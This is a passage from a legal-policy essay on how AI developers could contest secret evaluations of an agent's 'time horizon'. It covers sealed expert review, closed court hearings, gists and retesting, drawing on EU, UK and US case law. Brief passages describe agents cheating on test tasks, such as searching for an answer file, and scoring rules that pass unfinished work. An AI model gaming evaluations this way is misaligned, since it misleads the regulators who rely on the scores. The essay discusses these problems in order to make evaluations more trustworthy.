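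The majority's opinion contains a closer precedent for a government test. The government's lawyers acknowledged that the U.S. Civil Service Commission, which examined applicants for federal jobs, had persuaded courts to let only attorneys and professional psychologists see its tests, with limits on copying. The Commission, which kept its examinations secret, had therefore already accepted something like sealed review in litigation.

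Psychologists also had a professional code that forbade them to disclose tests to unauthorised people. Even so, the company's lawyer called trusting the union's psychologist "a very large risk". People who evaluate AI agents have no comparable licence to lose, so the agreement they sign would have to provide most of the protection.

### The European Commission's scheme

Articles 7 and 8 of the European Commission's 2026 regulation contain a working version of sealed review, which applies when the Commission is considering fining the provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider can ask for access to the file only after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The provider itself receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts blacked out.

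The Commission gives a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts access to "all documents on its file, without any redactions". The provider engages these experts and gives their names to the Commission in advance. They may not reveal what they read to anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure, and they may use it only in that case or in related proceedings under the AI Act. The Commission can send the documents electronically or require the experts to read some or all of them at its premises.

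When the Commission sets the terms, none of these people may be an employee of the provider or in a comparable position. The regulation does not stop them from joining the provider later, but if they go to work for it or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, they and the provider must promptly tell the Commission. They must also assure the Commission that they no longer have access to the documents and will keep the contents secret.

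Sometimes the experts will find something the developer needs to see. They have one week from receiving access to ask for a version that the developer may read, or for permission to bring in more experts. The Commission may agree only in exceptional cases, when the developer could not otherwise defend itself properly. A week is short for a long task, because an expert might spend most of it getting the working environment to run and discover the fault only afterwards.

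The provider has at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Article 7 does not pause this period while the Commission and the provider settle who may see the file, so the experts could lose part of it. Article 13 lets the provider ask for an extension before the deadline, if it gives reasons and the delay would not harm the case.

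This access comes too late for some of the decisions that matter most to a developer. For example, the Commission takes interim measures before it opens proceedings that may lead to a fine, and the scheme in Article 8 applies only once those proceedings are open. A horizon statute that used this scheme would have to make it available whenever a measurement restricted a model.

### Whether a task suite is an internal document

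It is unclear whether the European scheme would cover secret tasks. Article 8(5) excludes from the file "confidential information, correspondence, and internal documents" of the Commission and several other bodies, including its scientific panel. The regulation is new, and no court appears to have decided how this exclusion applies to a test.

The Commission could argue that tasks its staff wrote for its own repeated use are internal in the ordinary sense. The words "confidential information" also support its position. On its reading, Article 8(3) covers secrets that companies handed to the Commission, while Article 8(5) protects the authorities' own secrets. The Commission could add that the regulation allows it to have a provider's logs switched off to keep an evaluation confidential. It would be odd to hide the tasks from the provider during the test and then have to show them to people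 working for that provider.

A provider would reply that internal documents are drafts, opinions and notes in which officials discuss what to decide. The tasks are different because they produced the evidence, and a provider that disputes a scoring rule cannot answer the finding properly without seeing that rule. Under Article 8(3), the experts get the whole file, and the only express exception is for Article 8(4), which concerns harm to whoever submitted a document. According to the regulation's preamble, the Commission should also weigh the need for disclosure against the harm, document by document.

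The wording seems to favour the Commission, but the purpose of the right to be heard favours the provider. A court could reconcile the two by accepting that the suite as a whole is confidential but requiring sealed access to the few tasks on which a challenge depends. Article 8(5) leaves some room for this because it lets the Commission disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement.

The answer may also depend on who wrote the tasks. An outside research group is not among the bodies listed in Article 8(5), so its tasks would more naturally come under Article 8(4), and the Commission would have to weigh the group's loss from disclosure against the provider's need to see the tasks. If the evaluators kept the tasks and sent the Commission only the results, the tasks might never enter the Commission's file. A horizon statute could avoid these disputes by stating that outside experts may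 inspect tasks, scoring rules and transcripts under seal.

### Why experts need a working copy

Reading a document is often not enough to test it. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England and Wales on which treatments are worth their cost, limited a group of Alzheimer's drugs to patients with moderately severe disease. It relied on an economic model built by an academic institution. Eisai, which marketed one of the drugs, received a read-only copy of the model. Casemine's *Eisai Ltd, R (on the application of) v. National Institute for Health* explains that the company could see the formulas and data but could not change an assumption to see how much the result changed.

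NICE argued that checking the model was its own job, that the academics had rights in it, and that releasing a working copy would add two to three months. The Court of Appeal decided for Eisai in May 2008. In *Eisai Ltd, Regina (on the Application of) v National Institute for Health*, Lord Justice Richards wrote that the read-only copy limited the companies' "ability to make an intelligent response" on something central to the decision. He gave little weight to a few months' delay in a process that was already long. The court also distinguished the model from internal advice, which officials need not disclose. A provider could use this reasoning in an argument about Article 8(5), although English judgments do not bind the EU courts.

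NICE had to give every company and group in the consultation a working copy and 42 days to examine it and comment, according to PharmaTimes' *NICE Aricept court ruling*. The existing guidance stayed in force. Scrip's *UK Law Lords refuse NICE appeal in Eisai case* reports that after the House of Lords refused to hear NICE's appeal, NICE accepted that it must release working copies on request.

An expert who can only read a scoring rule is in Eisai's position. The rule may be a program of several hundred lines, and the quickest way to find out whether it passes unfinished work is to run it on some. But the court could order NICE to release its model widely because an economic model still works after companies have seen it. A test task may stop working once the developer has seen it, so the judgment supports giving a working copy to the reviewers but not to the developer.

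The regulator's contracts can also obstruct sealed review. In *Servier Laboratories Ltd, R (on the application of) v National Institute* (High Court of Justice, 2009), another drug company complained that NICE had withheld a model. NICE replied that it would have liked to disclose the model but had promised confidentiality to the owner of the underlying data. A regulator that buys tasks from outside authors should make them agree to sealed review before it pays them.

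### What outside experts found in a breath tester

In New Jersey, a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08% or more is guilty of drunk driving without further proof. Police estimated the level with the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine. Twenty defendants challenged its reliability. Draeger, the manufacturer, at first refused to show anyone the machine's source code.

After Draeger joined *State v. Chun* (2007), the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered a review by an independent software firm. The defendants would propose the firm and pay for it, Draeger could object to their choice, and the firm would have 90 days to report. The two sides could not agree on a firm, and the retired judge hearing the evidence did not feel equipped to choose one, so the court let each side hire its own. The firms reached different conclusions, and the judge heard ten more days of testimony.

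*State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008), a New Jersey Supreme Court decision, describes how Draeger's own expert found the one error that could produce a wrong result. If a driver's first two breath samples disagreed too much, the police took a third, which brought the number of readings to six. The program had space for only four, so it could leave out the lowest reading and report the next lowest, making the driver appear drunker. The individual readings were still correct, so the court ordered the state to recalculate the affected results with a formula instead of discarding them.

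Neither firm noticed a routine that raised some readings to compensate for an ageing sensor. The court learned about it near the end of testimony by Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code. The court found the routine scientifically sound. The defendants' expert reported thousands of programming errors, but the court found no evidence that they were more than matters of style or theory. It accepted the machine as generally reliable, on several conditions.

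Reviewers of a horizon test would face a similar problem. They could read every file and still miss something that the person who wrote the task could explain in a minute. They should be able to question the regulator's task writers and programmers, who already know the secrets. The regulator should also have its own reviewers look for faults, because the side that wanted to defend the machine made the most important discovery in New Jersey.

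Calibration was another possible source of error. The court's 2008 decision had also accepted results from machines calibrated by the state's procedure, according to a New Jersey Courts summary of a later case. In 2018 the court concluded that calibrating the machine without a thermometer traceable to the national standard undermined its reliability. Experts who review a horizon test need the tasks and programs, along with records of how staff ran the test and timed the human attempts.

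### How a sealed review could work for a horizon

In the invented case, the developer might nominate a statistician and five software engineers who know the kinds of work in the suite. The regulator could reject anyone with a conflict of interest, but the developer would choose the replacement. The two sides should settle the list before the test to avoid a delay like the one in New Jersey. The experts would work at the regulator's premises on computers with no outside connection, and they would leave their notes there. Each would sign an agreement with the regulator and face a fine for breaking it.

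The experts would not need to read every task, because they could use the run-by-run results to choose which ones to check. In the earlier example with 50 tasks, the model passed 20 of its 60 runs on tasks that take a person 20 hours. Suppose it passed all six runs on each of three of those tasks, and the experts suspect the scoring rules for those three. If they prove that two of the rules passed unfinished work, 12 passes become failures and a refit lowers the horizon from 10 hours to 8.4. Proving the same of the third rule lowers it to 7.7, below the threshold.

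But if the experts look only for undeserved passes, the correction will be biased. OpenAI's audits of coding tests found more scoring rules that reject correct work than rules that pass bad work. The regulator should be able to have the failed runs on tasks of similar length checked too, since rescoring some of them as passes would raise the horizon again.

For each disputed task, the experts should be able to:

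- run the agent's submitted work, the reference solution and deliberately incomplete solutions through the scoring program;
- read the full transcripts and rerun the task with a public model that works offline;
- change the human times, the scores and the curve, and refit the horizon;
- question the people who wrote the task, timed the human attempts or reviewed the runs for cheating.

The experts would then write two reports. The sealed report, for the regulator and any judge who later hears the case, would contain the instructions, the relevant code and the evidence for each fault. In the open report, they would tell the developer what type of fault they found, how many tasks it affects and how much correcting it changes the horizon. For example, they could write that three scoring rules accept incomplete work and that correcting them gives a horizon of 7.7 hours. The regulator should check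 the open report for task details within a fixed time but have no power to change the conclusions.

The developer would have to trust a conclusion it could not fully check, which was part of Justice White's complaint about the psychologist. The European scheme reduces this problem by admitting outside lawyers along with the technical experts. The lawyers and experts can discuss the evidence among themselves and present it at a closed hearing, while the developer uses the open report to decide whether to continue.

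The experts will sometimes need information from the developer's engineers, and a careless question could reveal a task. Asking about ten software projects to hide the one that matters gives little protection, because the developer can train its next model on all ten. Bringing information into the review room is safer than sending questions out.

| What the experts want to know | A question that would reveal the task | A safer way to find out |
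|---|---|---|
| Had the model seen the solution in training? | "Did you train on this project?" | Search an index of the training data inside the room |
| Did the model cheat in a way the reviewers missed? | "Could it have read the answer from this file?" | Ask the engineers about all known ways of cheating before opening any task |
| Did the harness interfere with the model? | "Why did this command fail?" | Reproduce the fault on a public task and ask about that |
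| Is the human time too long? | "How long would your staff need for this job?" | Have outside professionals attempt it under the same secrecy terms |

An index of a large model's training data may be too big to move or too valuable for the developer to hand over. The review would then have to rely on a dated list of the data sources, which is weaker evidence. Paying new people to attempt a task exposes it to more people, so the experts should do this only when how long people take to do it is likely to decide the case.

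Sealed review is practical within the 21-day deadline for a challenge that identifies particular tasks, but not for a search through the whole suite. If each expert needs two working days per task, all six can read three tasks in little more than a week. Reading a suite of 228 tasks would take each of them 456 working days, or nearly two years.

### Too few experts, and where they work next

Many engineers can assess a 20-hour software task, but few also understand how AI agents behave in tests. Those who do have often worked for a developer, an evaluation group or a company that supplies tasks. The European rule excludes the provider's current employees and anyone in a comparable position, which might include a consultant who works mainly for the provider. A former employee could still serve. A stricter rule would make the experts more independent of the developer but might leave too few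 to choose from. Since these experts work for one side, disclosing their past contracts may be enough, provided the regulator can have its own people check the findings.

The cost of the review would burden a small company more than a large one. In New Jersey, the defendants had to pay for their own software review. A statute could require the regulator to reimburse the developer for its experts' fees if they prove a fault that changes the result. The developer would then lose money only on failed challenges, and the regulator would have a reason to check its tasks before using them.

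Later employment is harder to control. An expert who joins the developer a year after the review may have returned every document and still remember that one task involved speeding up a trading simulator. The European duty to report the new job means the Commission learns of it, but it does not prevent the expert from using that memory. A three-year ban on working for any developer would give more protection, but many good candidates would refuse to serve. A narrower ban could cover only work on training data and agent testing, and could end when the regulator withdraws the tasks the expert saw. It would be less reliable, because outsiders would struggle to tell what the expert was doing inside the company.

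### How the risk of a leak grows

Assume that each expert has a 1% chance of leaking a task, whether deliberately or by accident, and that the experts' leaks are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of n experts leaks is

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each expert has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak among six experts is about 6%. If ten developers each send six experts to review the same suite, the chance rises to about 45%. These figures depend heavily on the 1%, which is only an assumption. If the chance per expert were 0.1%, the chance of a leak among all sixty would be about 6%.

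An expert might accidentally leak a scoring rule by going home and asking a commercial chatbot to explain a puzzling part of it, which sends that part to an AI developer. Using a computer without an outside connection prevents this during the review, and keeping the notes in the room makes it less likely afterwards. If the regulator also gave each expert a slightly different copy of a task, for instance with a changed file name, it might be able to trace a leak to its source.

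The number of experts matters less if they do not all see the same tasks. If each of the ten teams reads three tasks that no other team sees, the chance of a leak somewhere is still 45%, but the chance for any particular task is only 6%. A single leak would expose at most three tasks instead of the whole suite. Even a leak that small could affect a result, since five tasks accounted for most of the large drop in Claude Opus 4.6's horizon when METR removed the public tasks.

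Several developers may suspect the same task, because a lax scoring rule would give all their models surprisingly good results. Once a review finds a fault, the regulator should correct or remove the task and give later challengers that review's open report. If the first team found no fault, the next developer should have to explain what that team missed before the regulator lets six more people read the task. For some tasks, such as those that involve attacking computer networks, even one team may be too many, and a judge might have to examine the task without the developer's experts.

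## Judges examining the tasks in private

During in camera review, a judge reads secret evidence that one side of a dispute may not see. Britain has detailed rules for such reviews when the government excludes a foreigner on security grounds. *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes the rules and how they affected one man.

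ZZ, a French and Algerian national, lived in Britain from 1990 to 2005 and had a British wife and eight children. The government refused him entry in 2006. He appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court that can hear secret evidence. It found that he had been involved in terrorism in the 1990s, but acknowledged that he had seen little of the case against him and nothing on the critical issues. It gave its main reasons in a second, closed judgment that he could not read.

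### From sealed files to a closed judgment

A horizon statute could adapt the British procedure:

1. The regulator files the disputed tasks with the court, along with their scoring rules, human-time records and transcripts. It must include anything that helps the developer and explain why each item has to stay secret. A clerk checks the files against the hashes that the regulator published before the test.
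2. The court appoints a special advocate, a lawyer who represents the developer in the closed part of the case. The advocate talks to the developer before opening the files. After that, the advocate needs the judge's permission to tell the developer anything. The developer can still write to the advocate, but may get only an acknowledgment in return.
3. The judge hears the regulator and the advocate in private on what must stay secret, and approves a summary for the developer.
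4. The developer answers the summary. The judge hears arguments about the curve and the harness in open court, and arguments about the tasks in a closed session.
5. The judge publishes the result with as many of the reasons as possible. A closed annex identifies the faulty tasks and the evidence for each fault. Only the regulator, the advocate and any appeal court receive it.

In Britain, the government's chief law officer appoints the advocate. A developer would have more reason to trust one whom the court had chosen.

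### Who reads the tasks with the judge

A judge could also read the tasks with no advocate and hear only the regulator's explanation, which would expose the tasks least. If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking a task, as in the earlier calculation for outside experts, a judge and a clerk create a risk of about 2%, compared with 6% for a team of six. Judges also rarely go on to work for AI developers. But most judges cannot read code, and one who needed help with a scoring rule would have to ask the regulator, whose work is in dispute.

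A neutral expert would remove that dependence. American federal judges can already appoint their own experts, and an engineer could run unfinished solutions through a scoring program and report which ones pass. However, the expert answers the judge's questions and has no duty to search for faults that would help the developer. Finding someone suitable may also be hard, as the New Jersey courts discovered when they needed a firm to examine the breath tester. And if the developer cannot read the expert's report, the expert may in effect decide the case. In *ZZ*, the Court of Justice repeated the general rule that a judgment should not rest on documents a party had no chance to examine. The expert should therefore also write an open version of the report.

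Only the special advocate has the job of arguing for the developer. *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AHK and Others* (2009) describes the role as taking instructions before seeing the closed material, pressing for further documents or a summary, and testing the evidence. The advocate is not responsible to the person represented, so the developer could not dismiss a bad one. A lawyer is no better than a judge at spotting a bug, so the advocate would need an engineer. With four readers, the risk of a leak rises to about 4%, and the procedure starts to resemble a small sealed review in which the court, rather than the developer, picks the experts.

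### The case for letting a judge look

If no one outside the regulator could read the tasks, the regulator would be the only judge of a test that it wrote, ran and scored. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement in the case that became *Alderman v. United States* (1969). The government had secretly recorded a defendant's conversations, and the Court refused to rely on the Department of Justice's assurance that none of them was relevant to the prosecution.

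European judges are equally unwilling to accept an official's claim that something must stay secret. Under *ZZ*, the authority has to prove that disclosure would harm state security, and the court examines the question independently. A judge who checked a task suite this way might find that one disputed task had already leaked and could therefore be given to the developer. The House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) quotes Baroness Hale's observation that authorities elsewhere, "if pushed", have found that they could disclose more than they first thought.

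### What a judge will miss

Reading a task does not tell a judge what is wrong with it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difficulty in two criminal cases.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1966), six members of a miners' union faced three years in prison for conspiring to obtain the National Labor Relations Board's services by falsely stating that union officers were not Communists. Four important witnesses had testified to a grand jury in 1956. Three of them testified again at a trial in 1963, about conversations up to 15 years old. The fourth had died, so the prosecution used his testimony from an earlier trial. The defence asked to read the grand jury testimony, or at least to have the judge check it for contradictions. The judge refused both requests.

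The Supreme Court held that the defence lawyers were entitled to read the testimony. A judge could read it in private to help decide whether to release it, but this could not replace the lawyers' own reading once they had shown a particular need. The Court reasoned that in an adversary system "it is enough for judges to judge", and that even an able judge would overlook useful passages.

A footnote in *Dennis* cites a 1954 New York case that is closer to a secret test. Prosecutors relied on a secret identification mark to prove that a car was stolen, but would not tell the defence where the mark was. The court did not let them use the mark. Like a test task, a secret mark loses much of its value once the wrong people know about it.

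The defendants in *Alderman* included two men convicted of conspiring to pass defence information to the Soviet Union. Each defendant could challenge evidence from illegal recordings of his own conversations or of conversations on his premises. The government proposed that the trial judge read the transcripts first and give the defendants only what was arguably relevant. Five justices rejected the proposal because a judge might miss the significance of a chance remark that someone who knew the defendant's life would recognise. They thought court orders against further disclosure would give enough protection.

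A developer's engineers know their model's habits. Suppose a transcript shows an agent listing the contents of several folders before it writes any code. A judge would see an ordinary first step, but an engineer who has watched the model cheat on public tasks might recognise the start of a search for the answer file.

Neither decision gives a developer a right to read the tasks. Both protected people at risk of prison, and *Dennis* applied a federal rule of criminal procedure. The government in *Dennis* also conceded that secrecy no longer mattered much. The defendants in *Alderman* could see only the records of their own conversations and of conversations on their premises, much of which they already knew. A regulator could reply that its secrets are still valuable and that the developer knows none of them. But the Court's reasons for doubting a judge's unaided reading do not depend on the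 threat of prison, and they apply to code at least as well as to conversation.

The Court has been more open to private review of simpler questions. It wrote in *Alderman* that private review might be enough if a judge only had to compare a transcript with the trial evidence. In *Taglianetti v. United States*, it allowed a judge to check privately whether the government had correctly identified a defendant's voice and handed over all his conversations. Justice Stewart, concurring in *Giordano v. United States*, wrote that the Court had never ruled out private proceedings to decide whether the surveillance was lawful. Checking a task file against its published hash is a similarly simple comparison, while finding a gap in a scoring rule is closer to the problem in *Alderman*.

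### What the developer must be told

European courts have focused on how much a person must know when the evidence stays secret. A control order restricted AF's movements because the government suspected him of involvement in terrorism. A judge who reviewed the order found that the essence of the case against him was in secret material and that AF did not know what it was.

The House of Lords held in June 2009 that this was not enough. Following a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, Lord Phillips wrote that people in AF's position must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions. The government may keep its sources and the details of its evidence secret. But if the open case contains only general assertions and the secret evidence is decisive, the hearing is unfair, however strong that evidence is.

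The European Court had illustrated the difference with a man accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He can offer an alibi without learning who reported him, but if he is told only that he is a terrorist, he can only deny it. An advocate can point out contradictions and weak sources, but cannot supply an explanation that only the client knows.

In *ZZ*, the Court of Justice set a similar minimum for EU citizens whom a member state refuses to admit. The state can withhold evidence that would endanger people or reveal its methods, but it must always disclose the essence of its grounds. When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal held that confidentiality could not justify withholding that essence, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014). This requirement goes further than *Ralls*,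 which excused the American government from disclosing classified information.

AF and ZZ stood to lose much more than a company that has to delay a product. Lord Phillips saw some merit in the argument that fairness requires less when a restriction falls far short of detention, although he did not think the European Court would lower the minimum level of disclosure. But the reason for secrecy is weaker in a horizon case too. If a state can't withhold the essence of its grounds to protect an informant's life, a regulator will struggle to justify doing so to avoid writing new tasks.

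*Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), usually known as *Kadi II*, concerns the court's duty to look at the evidence itself. The EU had frozen Yassin Kadi's funds because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of al-Qaeda. The EU's General Court held that judges had to examine the information behind the listing even if it was secret, as Diritti Comparati's *Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial* explains. On appeal, the Court of Justice went through each reason for the listing and Kadi's reply to it, and found that the authorities had proved none of the reasons. According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), the Commission had no evidence to disclose beyond the UN's summary of reasons.

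Outside evaluators might measure a model's horizon, keep their tasks and send the European Commission only the results. If a provider then challenged a scoring rule in court, the Commission would have nothing to defend it with. Its contracts should therefore require evaluators to preserve every task and give it to a judge on request.

### A gist of a faulty task

British lawyers call a summary of secret evidence a gist. In a terrorism case, the suspect learns from the gist what the government believes he did. For a horizon measurement, the gist would be that the model completed a 20-hour software task in all six runs, a claim the developer could only deny.

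A gist that simply named the fault would be more useful, but nobody may know about the fault when the regulator writes the gist. A regulator that trusts its scoring rule will describe the rule as sound. The gist should therefore list, in general terms, what the instructions require and which of those requirements the scoring program tests. For an invented task, it could read:

> One expert estimated that Task 31 would take a human 20 hours. The agent must repair a program that combines records from several sources. Of the five requirements in the instructions, the scoring program tests three, which are that the output has the right format, number of records and totals. It does not test whether each record is correct or whether the program works on new data. The model passed all six runs. Reviewers flagged two of them for possible cheating and then cleared both.

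The developer can use this to argue that a program could pass by printing the expected totals without combining any records. If its model has done that on public tasks, the developer can submit those transcripts. It can also ask the judge to have an expert run the six submitted programs on new data.

The gist does not reveal the programming language, the data or the bug, so it would be hard to train a model for this task. It does reveal a weakness in the scoring, which a developer could exploit to raise its score on a later test. Before using the task again, the regulator can remove that danger by making the program test all five requirements.

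Under *AF*, the government must give a gist however strong the secret evidence is, so a regulator would have to give one even if the transcripts clearly showed six successes. There is also a practical reason to insist on one here, since OpenAI found serious flaws in SWE-bench Verified even after experts had checked every problem.

### When the regulator refuses to give a gist

Under the British rules, the government can refuse to release a summary even after the judge has ordered it to. The judge can then forbid it to rely on the material. If the material might help the other side, the judge can also require the government to concede a point.

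These two remedies can lead to opposite results for a horizon. In the earlier example with 50 tasks, the model passed all six runs on each of three suspect 20-hour tasks. Suppose the judge orders gists of all three and the regulator refuses. If the judge removes the three tasks from the calculation, the horizon falls from 10 hours to 8.2 and the duty still applies. If the judge makes the regulator concede that the 18 passes were failures, the horizon falls to 7.7 and the duty no longer applies.

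Removing the tasks would therefore be too mild a penalty. A regulator that suspected a fault could refuse to provide the gist, lose three tasks and keep its result. But an automatic concession could free a model that had really done the work, because the regulator was protecting a sensitive task. A statute could make the concession the default and allow removal only if a neutral expert has tested the scoring program and found no fault.

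### Deference to the regulator's technical judgment

Even a judge who has read the tasks and heard an expert may leave a doubtful result in place. When an American court reviews an agency's technical decision, it usually asks whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence, not whether the judge would have made the same one. Courts are especially reluctant to overrule agencies on scientific questions, because agencies have specialist staff that courts lack.

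If the regulator's expert estimates that a task takes 20 hours and the developer's expert says 14, both figures may be reasonable, and the judge will probably uphold the regulator's estimate. A scoring program that passes an empty file is harder to defend, and a judge should order a correction.

Many faults are less clear than that. Suppose the neutral expert finds that two of the three suspect scoring rules pass programs that fail on any new data. The third passes programs that meet four of the five requirements, and the regulator argues this is close enough to finished work. If a judge corrects the first two rules but defers to the regulator on the third, the horizon comes to 8.4 hours, which is still above the line, so deferring on a single rule can decide whether the duty applies.

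The developer might avoid deference by framing the dispute as a question of law. Whether an agent "completes" a task when it meets four out of five requirements depends partly on what the word means in the statute. Since 2024, American federal courts have interpreted unclear statutes for themselves instead of accepting any reasonable reading by the agency. A judge could decide that completion means meeting every written requirement and then leave the regulator to apply that definition.

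In *Kadi II*, Advocate General Yves Bot advised the Court of Justice of the European Union to conduct only a limited review of whether the listing was justified in substance. The Court instead examined the facts behind each reason. But it was deciding whether a man had done certain things, which judges routinely do. In technical matters, EU courts usually look for obvious errors, although they also check that the evidence is accurate and supports the conclusion.

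How much a private review can achieve therefore depends on the question.

| Question | Can a judge settle it from the file? | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Did the regulator use the published budget, number of runs and curve? | Yes | Compare the test records with the published procedure |
| Are these the tasks that the regulator registered before the test? | Yes | Compute the hashes and compare them |
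| Did the person who estimated a human time earn more for a higher figure? | Yes | Read the contract and the payment records |
| Does the scoring program ignore a written requirement? | Sometimes | A list of what the program tests, which an engineer may have to confirm |
| Did the agent cheat in a particular run? | Sometimes | The transcript, and often someone who knows the model's habits |
| Does the scoring program reject correct work or pass unfinished work? | No | A specialist who runs trial solutions through it |
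| Is the human time of a task realistic? | No | New attempts by skilled people, or an expert's estimate |

A judge working alone could quickly handle questions that need only a comparison of records. A dispute about a scoring program needs at least a neutral expert, and preferably an advocate who can tell the expert where to look. A statute could also let the judge decide these technical facts afresh rather than defer to the regulator. Otherwise, a court that finds a serious fault will usually send the measurement back to the regulator, which can correct the old result or test the model again.

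## Retesting on fresh tasks

When a court sends a faulty measurement back, the regulator can test the model again. A developer might ask for a new test at the outset, because then nobody on its side has to read the tasks. In disputes over the bar examination, which American law graduates usually have to pass before they can practise, several federal appeals courts have held that a state may refuse to review a failed paper if it lets the applicant sit another examination.

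### Retaking the bar examination

LeRoy Whitfield had failed the Illinois bar examination five times when he sued to see his papers and compare them with model answers. In *Whitfield v. Illinois Board of Law Examiners* (1974), the Seventh Circuit held that due process did not require this, because he could expose a grading error by retaking the examination. Whitfield told the court that he had since failed a sixth time. The judges added that he would learn little from his papers unless the examiners also explained their grades, which would be an intolerable burden with several hundred failures a year. They also thought disclosure would be unfair to people taking the examination for the first time. A regulator could similarly argue that showing its tasks to one developer would be unfair to developers that have not seen them.

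The Fifth Circuit reached the same result for Georgia in *Tyler v. Vickery* (1975). Judge Johnson summarises its reasoning in *Jones v. Board of Commissioners of the Alabama State Bar* (1984). Georgia held an examination every six months, and a hearing could easily take longer than that to arrange. A hearing would also serve only to find mechanical mistakes and arbitrary grades, which were unlikely to affect the same person twice.

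The court in *Tyler* supported this with arithmetic. If one in every hundred competent applicants fails because of a grading error, the chance that the same applicant fails three times for this reason is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Later opinions in *Jones* and a Colorado case, *Lucero v. Ogden*, wrongly give one in a million as the chance of two errors, which is one in 10,000.

Eduardo Lucero had failed the Colorado bar exam four times. On his last attempt he passed 13 of the 20 essay questions, one fewer than he needed. Colorado let him inspect his answers but not dispute the grades, and it put no limit on retakes. His inspection showed that the printout of his results left out question 20, but he had failed that question too. In *Lucero v. Ogden* (1983), Judge Barrett adopted the trial judge's analysis under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, including the point that a failed applicant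 can work as a law clerk until the next exam.

Alabama allowed only five attempts at the bar exam, and the plaintiffs in *Jones* argued that this limit made review necessary. Judge Johnson disagreed because the chance of five errors in a row was "staggeringly low". If the chance of an error were one in a hundred each time, the chance of five in a row would be one in ten billion. He also relied on a rule that let applicants check their papers for mistakes in copying the grades. The Supreme Court of Alabama followed him in *Puckett v. Alabama State Bar* (1992), which involved another applicant who had failed five times.

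Courts have refused even easy checks for the same reason. In the Fifth Circuit's *Brewer v. Wegmann* (1982), an applicant wanted to verify that the paper graded under her name was hers, but Louisiana had already destroyed the papers, and she lost. John Bowles had a similar suspicion in Georgia and asked only that a representative look at his answers and those of five other people. In *Bowles v. Askew* (1994), Justice Sears-Collins replied that even if someone had mixed up the papers, the chance of it happening again was minuscule.

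### The Fourth Circuit's doubts

Judge Craven (1976), of a federal appeals court, was not persuaded by the courts that preferred a new examination to a review. In *Richardson v. McFadden*, four Black law graduates challenged South Carolina's bar examination, which then allowed only three attempts. The examiners argued that anyone with the necessary skills would pass sooner or later. Craven answered that no state requires people to prove their competence repeatedly and that "once is enough". He added that preparing for another examination takes work and money, and that a delay in getting the licence is itself an injury.

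But his three-judge panel did not rule that applicants had a right to review. It upheld the trial judge's decision to let South Carolina's supreme court say first what review the state offered. The panel did order the state to pass two of the applicants, Hiram Spain and Patrick Kelly, because the examiners had treated similar borderline scores differently.

The full Fourth Circuit then reheard the case in *Richardson v. McFadden* (1977) and withdrew the relief for Spain and Kelly, partly because both had continued to fail later examinations. It rejected the other claims for the panel's reasons and did not discuss whether a new examination can replace a review, so the trial judge in *Lucero* treated Craven's remarks as a comment that decided nothing. The remarks have little authority as precedent, but Craven's point about delay applies to a developer at least as strongly as to a law graduate.

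### A second test for a developer

The bar cases rest on the assumptions that the next examination comes soon, that the applicant is free to take it, and that any error is rare and unlikely to recur.

A wait of six months, which the courts considered short, would be very long for an AI model. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an online analysis of METR's data, reports that time horizons are growing tenfold a year. At that rate, the leading models' horizon more than triples in six months. A developer disputing a 10-hour measurement could be competing with 30-hour models before its second test. A retest within a few weeks would be much fairer. METR needs only a week or two to run its suite, so the regulator could meet that schedule if the new tasks already existed.

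Preparing fresh tasks is expensive. A state writes a new bar examination every six months anyway, and one more candidate adds little to the cost. A regulator would have to write long tasks and pay people to time them, perhaps for a single developer. But it would face a handful of challenges a year instead of several hundred, so it could give each developer the hearing and explanations that the bar examiners could not provide. Administrative burden, which was a reason to prefer a new examination over a review in the bar cases, may therefore be a reason to prefer a review here.

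Unlimited attempts would also affect a horizon test differently from a bar exam. A law graduate who fails is supposed to study and return better prepared, and a state loses nothing if the next attempt shows real improvement. Even so, Johnson accepted that a state may stop after five attempts, because repeated failure is evidence about competence. He cited figures from Colorado, where 77% of applicants passed on their first attempt, 46% of those making a third and none of those making a fifth. In a horizon test, a developer hoping to avoid a duty wants a low result, and with enough attempts it will eventually get one below the threshold by chance, even if its model hasn't changed.

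The assumption about rare errors is the least realistic of the three. In *Singleton v. Louisiana State Bar Association* (1976), Judge Wisdom quotes a law review comment reasoning that if grading mistakes are rare, the same person is very unlikely to suffer one again. Horizon measurements near the line are wrong far more often than one time in a hundred. Some errors will also recur on every retest, because they come from the way the regulator builds or scores all its tests.

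### The same tasks or new ones

The regulator could retest a model by running it again on the same tasks. This would reveal a server failure, a wrong budget or a mix-up of model files, which is the equivalent in a horizon measurement of the mistake Bowles suspected. It would also show how much the result varies from run to run. But it would not correct any error caused by the choice of tasks.

A rough calculation suggests that most of the random error comes from differences between tasks. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run of a mixed task has a 50% chance of passing and the regulator runs every task six times, chance in the runs accounts for only 8% of the variance in the average score, and differences between tasks account for the other 92%. If the interval in the invented case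 behaves the same way, even unlimited reruns would narrow it only from 5–20 hours to about 5.1–19.5 hours.

A retest on fresh tasks changes both the runs and the tasks. For a proper retest, the regulator has to find tasks that are new in kind as well as in detail. METR groups its roughly 230 tasks into about 80 families, some with as many as 20 similar tasks. If the model is unusually good at one family, a new task from that family will probably give the same result as the old one.

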